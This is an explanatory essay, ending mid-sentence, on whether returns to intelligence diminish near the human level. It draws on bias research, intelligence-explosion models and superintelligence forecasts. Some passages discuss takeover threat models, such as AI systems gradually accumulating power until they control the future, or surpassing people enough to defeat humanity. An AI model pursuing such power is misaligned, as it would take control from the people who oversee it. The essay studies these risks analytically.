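# Diminishing returns to intelligence near the human level: what flaws in human thinking do and do not show

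## Flaws, room for improvement and returns

Returns to intelligence are the improvements in some outcome, such as money earned, games won or diseases cured, that follow from a given improvement in thinking. Whether they shrink once a mind reaches the level of the best humans is an open question in AI research, and forecasts of what very capable machines could do depend on the answer. Much of the argument starts from the systematic errors in human judgement that psychologists have documented since the 1970s. Some writers on AI infer from these errors that a designed mind could think far better than any person and would gain a great deal by it. Others reply that the errors only confirm that people are imperfect, and that a separate argument is needed to show that correcting them would gain much.

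### The Linda problem

The best-known of these errors is the conjunction fallacy, which is judging two things together to be more probable than one of them alone. They never can be, because every case in which both hold is also a case in which each one holds: P(A and B) ≤ P(A). In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, Tversky and Kahneman (1983) described a woman named Linda, who was 31, single, outspoken and very bright, and who as a student had majored in philosophy, cared about discrimination and joined anti-nuclear demonstrations. They asked 142 undergraduates whether it was more probable that Linda is a bank teller or that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. 85% chose the second answer, even though every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller.

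Tversky and Kahneman then tried a series of what they called "increasingly desperate manipulations" to get people to obey the conjunction rule. When they changed the plain option to "a bank teller whether or not she is active in the feminist movement", 57% still rated the conjunction higher. When they asked which statement people would bet on for a $10 prize, 56% picked the conjunction. Among 64 graduate students who had taken several statistics courses, 36% erred. Knowing the subject matter gave no such protection. In a medical version, with symptoms in place of Linda's occupations, practising physicians broke the rule 91% of the time on average.

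The error is easier to reduce than these figures suggest. Charness, Karni and Levin (2010), in *On the conjunction fallacy in probability judgment*, put the same question to students in California and found that 58% of those working alone got it wrong. The share fell to 33% among those offered $4 for the right answer, and to 10% among those who could also discuss the question in groups of three.

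Writers have drawn opposite lessons from results of this kind. In *Plenty of Room Above Us*, an essay from an online book about machine superintelligence, human irrationality is one of five reasons why machines could surpass people, and the human level is only "a minor pit stop" on the way to the highest intelligence that physics allows. Charness and colleagues concluded that the conjunction fallacy is of no serious concern for economics. (There is also a view on which Linda exposes no mistake at all. Erik Larson, a fellow of the Discovery Institute, an American think tank, argued in Mind Matters' *The Linda Problem Revisited, As If Reality Matters* (2025) that people hear a story and answer sensibly about the story. The drop from 85% to 56% when the question became a bet suggests that wording explains part of the result. It does not explain why a majority still preferred a bet that can never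 win when the other one loses.)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of Linda being a bank teller is 5%, and that four in five bank tellers who fit her description are feminists. A bet that pays $10 if she is a bank teller is then worth 50 cents on average, and one that pays $10 if she is a feminist bank teller is worth 40 cents. A student who picks the second bet breaks one of the simplest rules in probability theory, but loses only ten cents on average by doing so. The same mistake in a diagnosis could do far more harm. The experiment measures how often people make the mistake, but how much it matters depends on the task.

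### Errors and headroom

A *cognitive bias* is a systematic departure of human judgement from a stated standard, such as probability theory. The *human level* is the range of performance on a given task from an ordinary adult to the best living expert. This range can be wide, so anyone comparing something with "humans" has to specify which end they mean. In the rating-scale version of the Linda problem, 82% of untrained students erred, compared with 36% of graduate students who had taken statistics courses. A machine that never erred would therefore improve far more on the untrained students than on the graduate students.

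*Headroom* is the gap between human performance on a task and the best performance possible with the same information. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, gives tic-tac-toe as a classic example of a task with no headroom above the best humans. She regards the amount of headroom in the domains that matter as an open question, though her own guess is "a lot".

Error counts are a poor guide to headroom, as two made-up cases show. A shopper makes 100 choices between pairs of nearly identical goods worth about $10 each, and picks the worse one 40 times. Each mistake costs her ten cents, so she goes home with $996 worth of goods instead of the $1,000 a perfect chooser would have had. Her error rate is 40%, but her headroom is only 0.4%. In the second case, a mining company decides whether to dig at each of 100 sites. It decides correctly at 99 of them and earns $100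 million, but at the other site its geologists misread survey data that pointed to a deposit worth $400 million. A perfect reader of the same data would have earned five times as much, even though the company's error rate is only 1%.

The arithmetic behind both cases is the same:

loss from errors = number of decisions × error rate × average cost of an error

For the shopper this gives 100 × 0.40 × $0.10 = $4, and for the mining company 100 × 0.01 × $400 million = $400 million. An experiment like the Linda problem estimates the error rate but not the average cost of an error. There can also be room for improvement when there are no errors. A clerk who adds columns of figures without mistakes can't become more accurate, but anyone with a calculator will finish much sooner.

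*Headroom* is the distance still to go, and *returns* are the gain from each step along the way. Returns *diminish* when each step gains less than the previous step of the same size. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord describes a *ceiling* as a horizontal line that the curve of capability cannot cross. Returns can diminish with or without a ceiling. Gains of 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on never add up to more than 2. Gains of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on also shrink at every step, but their sum eventually passes any number, though it takes 12,367 steps to pass 10. Diminishing returns therefore do not imply that improvement stops, and even if there is a ceiling, it may be far above us. Returns are *steep* at the top of the human range if a step beyond the best humans still gains a large amount, and *flat* if it gains almost nothing.

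### From resources to power

People who disagree about returns are often talking about different steps in a process. Resources such as computing power, data and money produce ability, ability produces performance on tasks, and performance may in turn produce wealth, discoveries or power. Returns can be high at one step and low at another. Sotala, in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, similarly distinguishes how much more capable than humans AI could become from how easily anyone could acquire that capability. A task might leave enormous room for improvement that is too expensive for anyone to achieve.

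Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote in *Three Observations* (2025) that an AI model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it, so each equal gain in intelligence multiplies the resources needed by the same factor. But he also claimed that the socioeconomic value of linear gains in intelligence is "super-exponential". He could cite scaling laws, the measured relationships between a model's performance and the resources used, to support the first claim. The second is a forecast about the whole economy, and Altman's company needs investors to believe it.

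Even so, he is right to keep the two apart, as a simple model shows. Suppose that each tenfold increase in resources R adds one unit of ability, and that each unit of ability multiplies the value produced by m. Value then grows in proportion to R raised to the power log₁₀ m. If m is 2, spending ten times as much only doubles the value, so returns to money diminish sharply. If m is 10, value grows in proportion to spending. If m is 100, ten times the spending produces a hundred times the value. Ability grows with the logarithm of resources in all three cases, so we can't tell from that relationship alone whether further spending is worthwhile.

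The link from ability to performance can be surprising too. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, considered tasks made of many steps, where one wrong step ruins the whole. A system that gets each step right with probability p finishes t steps with probability pᵗ. The length of task at which its chance of success falls to one half is then

H = ln(0.5) / ln(p)

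This comes to about 7 steps at 90% accuracy per step, 69 at 99%, and 693 at 99.9%. The second improvement in accuracy is a tenth the size of the first (0.9 percentage points, compared with 9) but adds ten times as many steps.

The formula assumes that accuracy stays constant and that the system never corrects itself, but Sinha and colleagues found that real language models don't follow it. They gave the models a list of words with a number attached to each and had them keep a running sum, which required no outside knowledge or planning. All but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first step. Yet even the best of them, answering without intermediate reasoning, fell below 50% within 15 turns, whereas with a constant 99% accuracy per step this would have taken 69. This was partly because a model became more likely to err when its own earlier mistakes were in the preceding text, an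 effect that disappeared in models trained to reason before they answer. Larger models lasted considerably longer than small ones, even when both started out near-perfect. So a gain that is barely visible on a short test can matter a lot on a long task, though the formula doesn't reliably predict how much.

None of this shows that greater intelligence would bring large returns. Grace points out that the Manhattan Project took a hundred thousand people several years, even with John von Neumann, whom she calls "mythically smart", working on it. She thinks a somewhat superhuman mind might greatly reduce the effort that one particular research project requires, which is far less than outdoing humanity at research in general. In a winner-takes-all contest, by contrast, a tiny advantage in performance can decide who gets everything.

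### The problem of units

Diminishing returns means less gain from each *equal* step, but nobody has a scale for intelligence that shows which steps are equal. IQ test designers set the average score at 100 and fit the results to a bell curve with a standard deviation of 15 points. A score therefore gives a person's rank within a population, and there is no reason to think that the step from 100 to 115 is the same increase in intelligence as the step from 130 to 145. Nor does a score of 140 mean twice the intelligence of a score of 70, since a score of zero would not mean an absence of intelligence. The scale also has nobody left to rank beyond the best humans, because a score of about 195 already corresponds to one person in eight billion.

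Elo, the chess rating system, is a better scale because a difference in rating predicts results. A lead of 400 points, for example, means odds of 10 to 1. But Elo has no natural zero either. Ord explains that it is the logarithm of a more basic quantity, a playing strength defined so that the odds between two players equal the ratio of their strengths. People who describe the progress of chess programs as linear are measuring it in Elo, but they could call the same progress exponential if they measured it in odds.

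Here is an invented chess program that starts level with a fixed opponent and then goes through four new versions (ignoring draws):

| Version | Elo lead | Odds of winning | Games won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 1 | 400 | 10 to 1 | 90.9% |
| 2 | 700 | 56 to 1 | 98.3% |
| 3 | 900 | 178 to 1 | 99.4% |
| 4 | 1,000 | 316 to 1 | 99.7% |

The gains in Elo shrink with every version, from 400 points to 300, 200 and 100, while the gains in odds grow from 9 to 46, 122 and 138. The number of games won could hardly increase after version 2. All the columns describe the same program playing the same opponent, but the order of the versions is the only result they have in common.

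Whether performance has a ceiling can depend on how it is measured. Ord compares the share of answers that a system gets right, which cannot exceed 100%, with the average time it runs between failures, which grows without limit as that share approaches 100%. An infinite time between failures would mean only that the system no longer makes mistakes on one kind of task, not that its intelligence is unlimited.

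The practical remedy is to name both the input and the outcome in any claim about returns, because "returns to intelligence diminish" is neither true nor false until both are specified. Where possible, both should be quantities with units of their own, such as dollars of computing for the input and patents, games or dollars of revenue for the outcome. (In the calculation with R and m above, the unit of ability had dropped out by the end.)

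### Slightly beyond the best humans

For catastrophic risk, the returns to intelligence that matter most are those just above the level of the best humans, since any system that far surpasses people has to pass through that range. Grace's outline of the case for AI risk says superhuman AI might destroy humanity quickly because it reaches exceptional heights of intelligence, or because highly destructive ideas are available to "minds only mildly beyond our own". If being slightly better than the best human strategist or weapons designer gives a system much more power, then that system is already dangerous by itself, and it may arrive before anyone has had practice with weaker ones. If returns in that range are flat, the same system is more like one extra brilliant colleague. The danger would then have to come from large numbers of copies, speed, positions that people hand over, or many rounds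 of AI designing better AI, which the mathematician I. J. Good called an intelligence explosion. Flat returns would probably give people time to notice these developments, but would not rule out the slower route that Grace also describes, in which AI systems gradually accumulate power and resources until they control the future.

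## The argument from human error to much better minds

The argument that runs from human error to much better minds has five premises, though few of the people who make it state them all:

1. People make systematic errors in reasoning.
2. The errors come from accidents of human evolution and biology.
3. A designed mind need not share them.
4. A mind without them would perform much better than people do.
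5. Such a mind could use its advantage to design a still better one, which could do the same again.

If all five hold, minds far better than ours are possible, and they may arrive soon after the first machine that matches us.

The claim that people err systematically has the most evidence, including the Linda problem and many other results. It is harder to judge whether the errors are accidents. Some limits on human brains clearly are accidents, such as the limit that the width of the birth canal places on skull size. Biases may be different, because some psychologists regard them as a consequence of reasoning with limited time, memory and computation, and a machine's resources are limited too.

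The third premise requires only that a designed mind *could* be free of human errors. Luke Muehlhauser's *Plenty of Room Above Us* supports it by pointing out that engineers can build machines from the ground up on approximations of ideal Bayesian reasoning, in which every belief changes with the evidence exactly as probability theory requires. He called this a leading paradigm in the design of artificial agents, which it no longer is. Developers now train large neural networks on text that people wrote, so a machine may pick up human errors along with human knowledge. The premise is still plausible as a claim about what is possible, but it doesn't describe the systems that companies build.

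These three premises support only the conclusion that a designed mind could be *better* than ours. The fourth premise extends this to "much better", but it needs evidence that an experiment on errors can't provide. Removing errors recovers only the value lost to them. Someone who loses a tenth of the value of their decisions to mistakes would gain 11% by making none, while someone who loses nine tenths would do ten times as well. The fifth premise offers another way to reach "much better". If each gain helps to produce the next, even a small first advantage might grow into a large one. So the argument can still work if either the fourth or the fifth premise is false, but not if both are.

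### Biases, hardware and arriving first

Muehlhauser sums up the case from biases by saying that "human brains do nothing like optimal belief formation or goal achievement". Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, wrote a book about the mind's flaws called *Kluge*, an engineers' word for a clumsy makeshift. In a later essay he lists shaky memory, weak self-control and confirmation bias (the habit of favouring evidence for what one already believes), and he thinks that "more impressive minds than ours could be imagined". But he doesn't claim that such minds would have a large advantage over us. He regards intelligence as having many dimensions, with machines far ahead on some and behind on others, and he wants machines to supplement people where people are weak, as calculators already do. Someone can therefore accept everything psychologists have found about human error and still accept the argument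 only as far as its third premise.

A separate argument starts from hardware. Of the five advantages that Muehlhauser gives machines, only one is rationality. The others are faster signals, longer chains of sequential steps, greater size, and the ability to inspect and edit their own workings. Human nerve fibres carry signals at 75 metres per second or slower, and he says that a machine can pass them along "about four million times more quickly". (This is the speed of light divided by 75 metres per second. It compares how fast signals travel, and no one has measured a machine thinking four million times faster than a person.)

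The possible advantages of machines in speed, size and copying do not depend on human biases. A person who reasoned perfectly would still have slow nerves and a small skull, and could not make copies of herself. A machine that reasoned exactly like an average person, including getting the Linda problem wrong just as often, could still do a year's thinking in under nine hours if it ran a thousand times faster.

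Speed of this kind may not amount to greater intelligence. The AI researcher Toby Walsh (2016), in *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, objected that a dog that thinks faster is still unlikely to play chess. Roman Yampolskiy (2017), in *The Singularity May Be Near*, replied that a dog with thousands of years of training might learn to play a decent game, though he admitted that this is speculation until someone can test it on a simulated dog. Walsh's objection seems right for tasks that a mind can't do at all, but it is much weaker for the many tasks that people can do only slowly, such as checking a long proof or reading every paper in a field.

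Sotala quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom's distinction between three kinds of superintelligence. A *speed superintelligence* thinks faster than people, a *collective superintelligence* consists of many smaller minds that together outperform any existing system, and a *quality superintelligence* is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter. More hardware leads fairly directly to faster minds and to more of them, but it leads to quality only if more computation also allows thoughts that no person could have at any speed.

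In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom also suggested that humans are probably the stupidest biological species able to start a technological civilisation, and that we have this role because we got there first. If intelligence rose slowly over millions of years until it was just sufficient for farming, writing and science, and those inventions then spread within a few thousand years, evolution had too little time to improve the brain much further. We would then expect the people who build the first computers to be only slightly above the minimum intelligence needed to do so. Muehlhauser makes a similar point when he calls human ability "a narrow, accidental, temporary marker".

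This would be true even of a species without any biases. However, we can't infer how far we are from the maximum from being close to the minimum. Walsh sees no reason to suppose that human intelligence is near any limit, or that the limits must be far beyond it. Sotala notes that noise and incomplete measurements limit any forecaster, but that it doesn't follow that people are anywhere near those limits. Bostrom's argument makes it unlikely that we are exactly at the maximum, but it doesn't establish that the next step up in intelligence would be worth much.

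### Recent statements of the case

The latest versions of the argument rely very little on cognitive biases. In *From AGI to ASI*, a report mainly by Google DeepMind researchers, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) consider it unlikely that AI will level off around the human level, at least if groups of AI systems count as well as single ones. Their table of the advantages of digital minds lists speed, memory, exact copying, shared experience and the ability to move between computers, but not freedom from bias. They count a system as superintelligent if, roughly, it reliably beats tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on one problem for ten years with 2010 technology.

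This account relies mainly on the number of copies of AI systems that could run. Genewein and colleagues estimate that *effective compute*, which combines the amount of hardware with the efficiency of the programs that run on it, grows about tenfold a year. If that lasted for a decade, ten billion AI systems could run for each one running today, which is more than the number of people alive. Genewein and colleagues find it hard to deny that millions or billions of them running at great speed would amount to superintelligence, even if each were only as capable as a person.

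They also discuss AIXI, a mathematical definition of an agent that does as well as possible on average across all computable tasks, with simpler tasks counting for more. No computer can run AIXI, but programs can approximate it, and in principle the approximations improve with more computing. Brute-force versions, however, need very rapidly growing resources for linear improvements in intelligence. So in this theory intelligence can go far beyond the human level, but the most obvious way to increase it has severely diminishing returns.

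Genewein and colleagues accept that any mind would face limits. Experiments on living things and economies take time, building things takes energy, measurements are never exact, and some mathematical problems have no practical solution. They also take seriously the possibility of an "abstraction barrier", which would let systems that learn mostly from human writing recombine human concepts but not discover fundamentally new ones. They suggest that a model trained only on texts from before Newton would be very unlikely to reason its way to general relativity. If this barrier exists, individual systems might stay near the human level, and only large groups of them would go far beyond it.

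Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who think that superintelligent AI would kill everyone, argue from thresholds instead. In *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they compare AI progress with a nuclear chain reaction, in which a smooth change in the material can have an abrupt effect. The reaction dies out if each neutron leads to slightly less than one new neutron on average, and runs away if it leads to slightly more than one. Starting from 100,000 neutrons, a factor of 0.99 leaves about four after a thousand generations, while a factor of 1.01 gives about two billion.

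Whether intelligence behaves like this is an empirical question, and their main evidence is the difference between human and chimpanzee brains. They concede that nobody knows where the thresholds are or how close today's systems are to them. They also say their conclusion doesn't require AI to improve itself or to progress quickly, only that it keeps getting better at predicting and steering the world until it surpasses us. Their argument therefore doesn't need the fifth premise, but it depends more on a different claim about returns, that surpassing people at prediction and planning brings enough power to defeat humanity.

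### Good's intelligence explosion

The classic statement of the fifth premise is a 1965 passage by I. J. Good, which David Chalmers treats in *The Singularity* as the basic argument for an explosion of intelligence. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Good argued that since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design even better machines. This would lead to an "intelligence explosion", and the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make.

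Good's definition begins with a machine that is already far better than any human. His argument may show that such a machine would leave us even further behind, but it can't explain how a slightly better machine becomes a much better one. Chalmers starts with a less capable machine. In Yampolskiy's summary of the reasoning, if an AI can create a slightly more capable AI, and each successor can do the same, then after enough generations the result is superintelligent. This reasoning depends on what Chalmers calls the *proportionality thesis*, that increases in intelligence lead to proportionate increases in the ability to design the next generation.

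Chalmers recognised that the thesis might fail. Perhaps a 10% increase in intelligence produces only a 5% increase in the next generation, which produces a 2.5% increase in the one after that, and so on. Every machine in this series improves on the one before it, as Good's argument requires, but the improvements compound to a total gain of only about 21%, however long the process continues.

Walsh's more basic doubt was that people confuse the intelligence to do a task with the ability to improve one's own intelligence at that task. He observed in 2016 that deep learning had succeeded with speech and images but had not improved itself. Yampolskiy answered that a system better than people at everything would also be better at AI research. Still, he thought this was probably Walsh's strongest objection, since nobody knows how far intelligence can be improved.

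Walsh's observation is now out of date. Ord cites AI systems that have found better optimisation algorithms for training neural networks, designed a more efficient way of multiplying matrices, and helped to write the code of new AI systems. Walsh's distinction still matters because these examples show that machines can contribute to better machines, but they don't show whether each improvement makes the next one larger or smaller.

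### Shrinking gains

Walsh also argued that most AI systems had shown diminishing returns, with easy progress at first and great difficulty later. If each generation improves by half as much as the last, he wrote, the system will never more than double its intelligence. In his series, 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + ..., the first term is the starting level. Yampolskiy replied with the series 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ..., which grows without limit.

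Both sums are correct, but neither is evidence about AI. Yampolskiy concluded that it is "just as possible" that returns will not diminish, but the existence of a suitable series doesn't show how likely that is. How quickly the gains shrink and how long each generation takes matter more than whether the total has a limit. If a system starts at level 1, first gains 1/2, and then gains 99% of the previous amount each time, its total can never exceed 51. After 500 generations it has nearly reached that limit, while a system that follows Yampolskiy's series is still below 7 and will need about eight billion trillion generations to pass 51. For any practical purpose, the bounded system is the more explosive one.

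The philosopher David Thorstad has tried to settle the matter with data. According to the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of his paper *Against the Singularity Hypothesis*, the number of transistors in the best circuits rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022. If intelligence had grown at the same rate, computers would have become 33 million times more intelligent. Instead, exponential improvements in hardware brought only linear gains on problems such as chess, Go, protein folding and weather prediction.

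This is good evidence that performance does not rise in step with hardware, but weaker evidence against an intelligence explosion. If the chess gains are measured in Elo points, steady gains mean exponential growth in the odds of winning. Thorstad's figures also relate hardware to performance, whereas the fifth premise is about how better performance affects the next round of research. To test that premise, we would need to know how much faster AI improves when the researchers improve.

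### Ord's growth equation

Ord begins his analysis of this feedback with an equation that economists use for growth:

dA/dt = k × Aʳ

Here A is some measure of an AI system's capability, dA/dt is the speed at which A increases, k is a constant, and r describes how strongly capability feeds back into its own growth. Doubling capability doubles the speed of progress if r is 1, less than doubles it if r is below 1, and more than doubles it if r is above 1.

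The equation implies that each doubling of A takes 2¹⁻ʳ times as long as the previous one. Suppose that the first doubling takes a year. The time needed for ten doublings, which multiply A by about 1,000, is then as follows:

| r | Kind of growth | Length of each doubling | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | linear | 2 times the last | 1,023 years |
| 0.5 | quadratic | 1.41 times the last | 75 years |
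| 1 | exponential | same as the last | 10 years |
| 1.5 | hyperbolic | 0.71 times the last | 3.3 years |
| 2 | hyperbolic | half the last | 2 years |

When r is above 1, the doublings shorten so fast that infinitely many of them fit into a finite time, and the curve approaches a vertical line. Ord calls this a *singularity* in the mathematical sense, but doubts that anyone in the field expects A to become infinite. When r is below 1, there is no explosion, but the equation puts no ceiling on A. With r at 0.5, the system still improves a thousandfold within a human lifetime, even though returns diminish throughout.

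To see where r might come from, Ord takes a model by the economist Charles Jones, in which ideas become harder to find as a field advances:

dA/dt = δ × Lᵟ' × A¹⁻ᵝ

L is the number of researchers and δ is the productivity of each. The exponent δ' is at most 1, because researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. β is above 0, because the easiest discoveries come first. With a fixed number of human researchers, progress in this model is slower than exponential. But if AI systems do the research, the amount of labour is the available computing power multiplied by A, the efficiency of the AI. Substituting this for L gives r = 1 + δ' − β, so r is above 1 whenever δ' is larger than β. With invented values of 0.6 for δ' and 0.4 for β, r is 1.2 and growth is explosive. If β is 0.8 instead, r is 0.8 and each doubling takes longer than the last.

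Genewein and colleagues make a similar comparison with real figures. Keeping up Moore's law, the steady doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, takes about 18 times as many researchers as in the 1970s. At their estimated growth rate for effective compute, 18 times as many artificial researchers could be run at the same cost after a little over a year. They add that this applies only to the thinking part of research, since the new researchers would still have to wait for experiments. Duplicated work would also reduce the gain. If δ' were 0.5, 18 times as many researchers would get only about 4.2 times as much done.

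In this version of the model, A measures efficiency, not intelligence. A more efficient system does the same work with less computing, so its owner can run more copies of it, whereas a more intelligent system can do work that the old one could not. Ord therefore calls the result an "efficiency explosion" or "labour explosion". He sees it as something of a lower bound, because AI researchers could also work on making AI more intelligent, but he admits that an actual intelligence explosion remains to be modelled. A vast workforce of human-level researchers might discover how to build much better minds, but the equation doesn't guarantee it. Ord also notes that even unlimited computing might not produce excellence in fields with no clean way to rate answers.

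Efficiency has the advantage of a clear unit, whereas for intelligence the value of r depends on the scale. If A grows exponentially, r is 1, but the logarithm of A grows linearly, so using the logarithm as the measure gives an r of 0 for the same machines.

### Where growth could stop

In the equation, improvement is continuous, but developers have to design, train and test each new system. Ord calls the time this takes the *generation time*. He proves that if it can't fall below some minimum, there is no singularity, no matter how much each generation gains. But if it shrinks towards zero fast enough, even gains of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on produce a singularity.

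He illustrates this with a model by Ray Solomonoff, an early AI researcher. Computing speed doubles after two years, which makes the AIs doing the research twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the next six months, and so on. Infinitely many doublings fit within four years. But suppose each generation takes at least a month, because factories need time to make the chips. The first five doublings still take just under four years, but after that the speed doubles once a month. There is no longer a singularity, but speed still increases 4,096-fold every year until it meets some other limit.

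Ord expects something other than the need for experiments to stop the growth of AI intelligence first. Even an optimal reasoner would need experiments, but growth might stop well before anyone built one. The best possible neural network may be far worse than the best possible program that uses the same amount of computing, and the available data may leave out much of what a system needs to learn. Limitations in the AI that started the process may stall progress even earlier. So an intelligence explosion could happen and then level off far below the highest intelligence that physics allows, perhaps at different levels for different starting systems.

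Early measurements can't settle the question either. A value of r above 1 over some range is evidence for an explosion, but Ord points out that slow growth in one range can give way to faster growth in another, or the reverse. Near the boundary, small differences in r change the outcome completely, and current measures of intelligence are rough. He also warns against taking too much comfort from the obstacles to a singularity. If AI made research ten times faster without changing the shape of the curve, each year would still bring a decade of progress at the human pace.

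## Whether human errors are waste or the price of limited resources

The argument from human error rests on the premise that biases are accidents of biology that a designer could leave out. Whether that is right depends on why people make the errors. Some errors may be *waste*, meaning the person had everything needed to do better and gained nothing by doing worse. Others may be a *saving*, because avoiding them would have taken more time or effort than it was worth. An error may also be an *artefact*, which appears only because a test asks a question in a misleading form. Removing either waste or a saving brings a gain, but removing a saving also takes extra thinking. With an artefact there is nothing to remove, since people reason well enough outside the test.

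### Artefacts of the question

The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer has defended the artefact reading for decades. Gigerenzer (1991) argued that most so-called cognitive illusions don't violate probability theory. He prefers to judge a way of thinking by its *ecological rationality*, which is how well it works in the environment where people use it, and not only by whether it obeys a rule of logic or probability.

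His best-known evidence concerns a question about breast cancer screening. Suppose that 1% of women of a certain age have breast cancer. A woman who has it gets a positive mammogram with a probability of 80%, and a woman who doesn't have it gets one with a probability of 9.6%. If a woman tests positive, how likely is it that she has cancer? Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, gives

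(0.01 × 0.80) / (0.01 × 0.80 + 0.99 × 0.096) = 7.8%

In an early study of this problem, 95 out of 100 physicians answered between 70% and 80%. Psychologists call this error *base-rate neglect* because the physicians gave far too little weight to how rare the disease is.

Gigerenzer and Hoffrage (1995), in *How to Improve Bayesian Reasoning Without Instruction*, suspected that the percentages caused the errors. They restated the problem in *natural frequencies*, which are counts of cases as a doctor might meet them over the years. Out of every 1,000 women, 10 have breast cancer. Eight of these 10 test positive, and so do 95 of the other 990. So 8 of the 103 women who test positive have cancer, which is again 7.8%.

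They gave 15 problems of this type to 60 students in Salzburg, none of whom knew Bayes' theorem. Each student solved every problem twice, a week apart and in different versions. Some versions used probabilities and others natural frequencies, and each format came in a long form with three pieces of information and a short form that combined them into two. An answer counted only if it was exact, apart from rounding, and the student's notes showed a valid method. The share of answers that passed was as follows:

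| | Probabilities | Natural frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| Long form | 16% | 46% |
| Short form | 28% | 50% |

Natural frequencies almost tripled the share of correct answers in the long form, without any teaching. In Gigerenzer and Hoffrage's second experiment, percentages that described groups, such as "80% of women with breast cancer", didn't help. Students gave 60 correct answers out of 540, compared with 66 when the percentages described a single person. Natural frequencies also help physicians, whose answers to diagnostic problems were correct 46% of the time in that format (Gigerenzer and Hoffrage, 1999).

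These effects are large, but they don't show that the error is only an artefact. Half of the students' answers were wrong even in the easiest version, and later research has found that most people still fail such problems with natural frequencies. The short form also helped students working with probabilities, which suggests that the amount of arithmetic matters. Natural frequencies require one addition and one division of whole numbers, while the original version requires multiplying decimals several times. So the experiment may show that people reason correctly when the question suits the human mind, or that they make fewer mistakes when someone has already done part of the calculation. The second explanation is closer to the view that errors save effort.

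The Linda problem also becomes much easier when it is posed in terms of frequencies. *On Narrow Norms and Vague Heuristics* (Gigerenzer, 1996) reports that the error rate drops from about 85% to 20% or less when experimenters ask how many people like Linda are bank tellers and how many are feminist bank tellers. It adds that "probable" can mean "plausible" in ordinary English, and that between 20% and 50% of people take "Linda is a bank teller" to imply that she is not a feminist. These ambiguities explain part of the result, but a majority still made the error when Tversky and Kahneman reworded the option to rule out the implication that she is not a feminist.

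### Kahneman and Tversky's reply

Kahneman and Tversky (1996), in *On the Reality of Cognitive Illusions*, answered that they had themselves shown in 1983 that stating a problem in absolute frequencies largely eliminates conjunction errors, and that judgements of frequency can be badly biased too. In their strongest example, people learned from experience, as Gigerenzer's imagined doctor does. Over 250 trials, participants guessed from a patient's symptoms which of two diseases the patient had, and were told the right answer each time. One disease was three times as common as the other. Afterwards the participants estimated how often each symptom went with the rare disease, and their estimates matched what would be expected if both diseases were equally common.

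If the common disease is three times as common as the rare one, and a symptom is three times as likely in patients with the rare disease, the two ratios cancel. Half of the patients with the symptom then have the rare disease, but someone who ignores the base rates will say three quarters.

Gigerenzer agreed that judgements of frequency can fail and said he had never claimed otherwise. He wanted to know when and why they fail, and he complained that Kahneman and Tversky's explanations were so vague that one of them would fit almost any result. By this stage the two sides disagreed less about the data than about what psychologists should study. Kahneman and Tversky themselves summarized base-rate neglect by saying that people give base rates too little weight but don't ignore them.

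Both sides also give reasons to doubt that a list of biases shows the overall quality of human thought. Kahneman and Tversky explain that they studied errors to learn how judgement works, as vision researchers study illusions, and that the shortcuts behind the errors are often useful. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage remark that researchers can always design problems that people will solve, or problems that they won't. The famous biases are therefore failures that experimenters went looking for, and they don't show what share of ordinary decisions goes wrong.

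*The Bias Bias in Behavioral Economics* (Gigerenzer, 2018) disputes the common view that biases are both persistent and harmful in real life. These are separate claims, and the experiments with natural frequencies bear only on persistence. A doctor who believes that a positive mammogram means a 75% chance of cancer, when the true chance is 8%, does no harm if she would order the same further tests either way, but a great deal of harm if she recommends surgery straight away. An error that occurs only with percentages can still hurt patients, because medical leaflets and textbooks use percentages.

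Some writers use the artefact reading to answer claims about AI. In *Why Humans Aren’t That Biased, and Machines Aren’t That Smart*, published in Mind Matters, Erik Larson says that AI enthusiasts make machine intelligence look close by exaggerating human stupidity. He has a point about some uses of the Linda problem. However, he concedes that computers calculate faster and play better chess, and no finding about the wording of psychology experiments could change that. Even if every known bias turned out to be an artefact, which would remove the first premise of the argument from biases, the argument from hardware would be unaffected.

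### Errors that save effort

The economist Herbert Simon held that people lack the time and mental capacity to optimise, so they look for an option that is good enough. *Resource rationality* is a stricter version of this idea, which says that people make the best possible use of their limited time, memory and computation. A resource-rational mind finds the best trade-off between the quality of a decision and the time and effort spent thinking about it, so it may make the same errors again and again.

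Vul, Goodman and colleagues (2014), in *One and Done?*, worked out what this implies for a choice between two options. Suppose a driver must decide between a bridge and a tunnel. Given everything she knows about the traffic, the better bet has a probability p of being faster, where p is somewhere between 50% and 100%. A perfect reasoner would always choose the better bet and be right with probability p. The driver can't work out p, but she can imagine one way the traffic might turn out, and she imagines each possibility as often as it would really occur. Vul and colleagues call this drawing a *sample*. If she draws one sample and acts on it, she chooses the better bet with probability p, and she is right with probability

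p² + (1 − p)²

With several samples she goes with the majority. If all values of p are equally likely, her accuracy for an odd number of samples k falls short of perfection by 1/(4(k + 2)), which gives the following results:

| Samples | Share of correct choices |
|---|---|
| None (a coin toss) | 50.0% |
| 1 | 66.7% |
| 3 | 70.0% |
| 5 | 71.4% |
| Unlimited | 75.0% |

Perfect reasoning would raise the driver's accuracy by only 8.3 percentage points, although a psychologist who watched her would think her reasoning badly flawed. With one sample, she picks the worse bet in a quarter of her decisions, and she may choose differently on two days when she has the same information. Even a perfect reasoner would pick the slower route a quarter of the time, because the available information doesn't settle which route will be faster.

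The loss is small because most of her mistakes happen when the two options are nearly equal, as three values of p illustrate:

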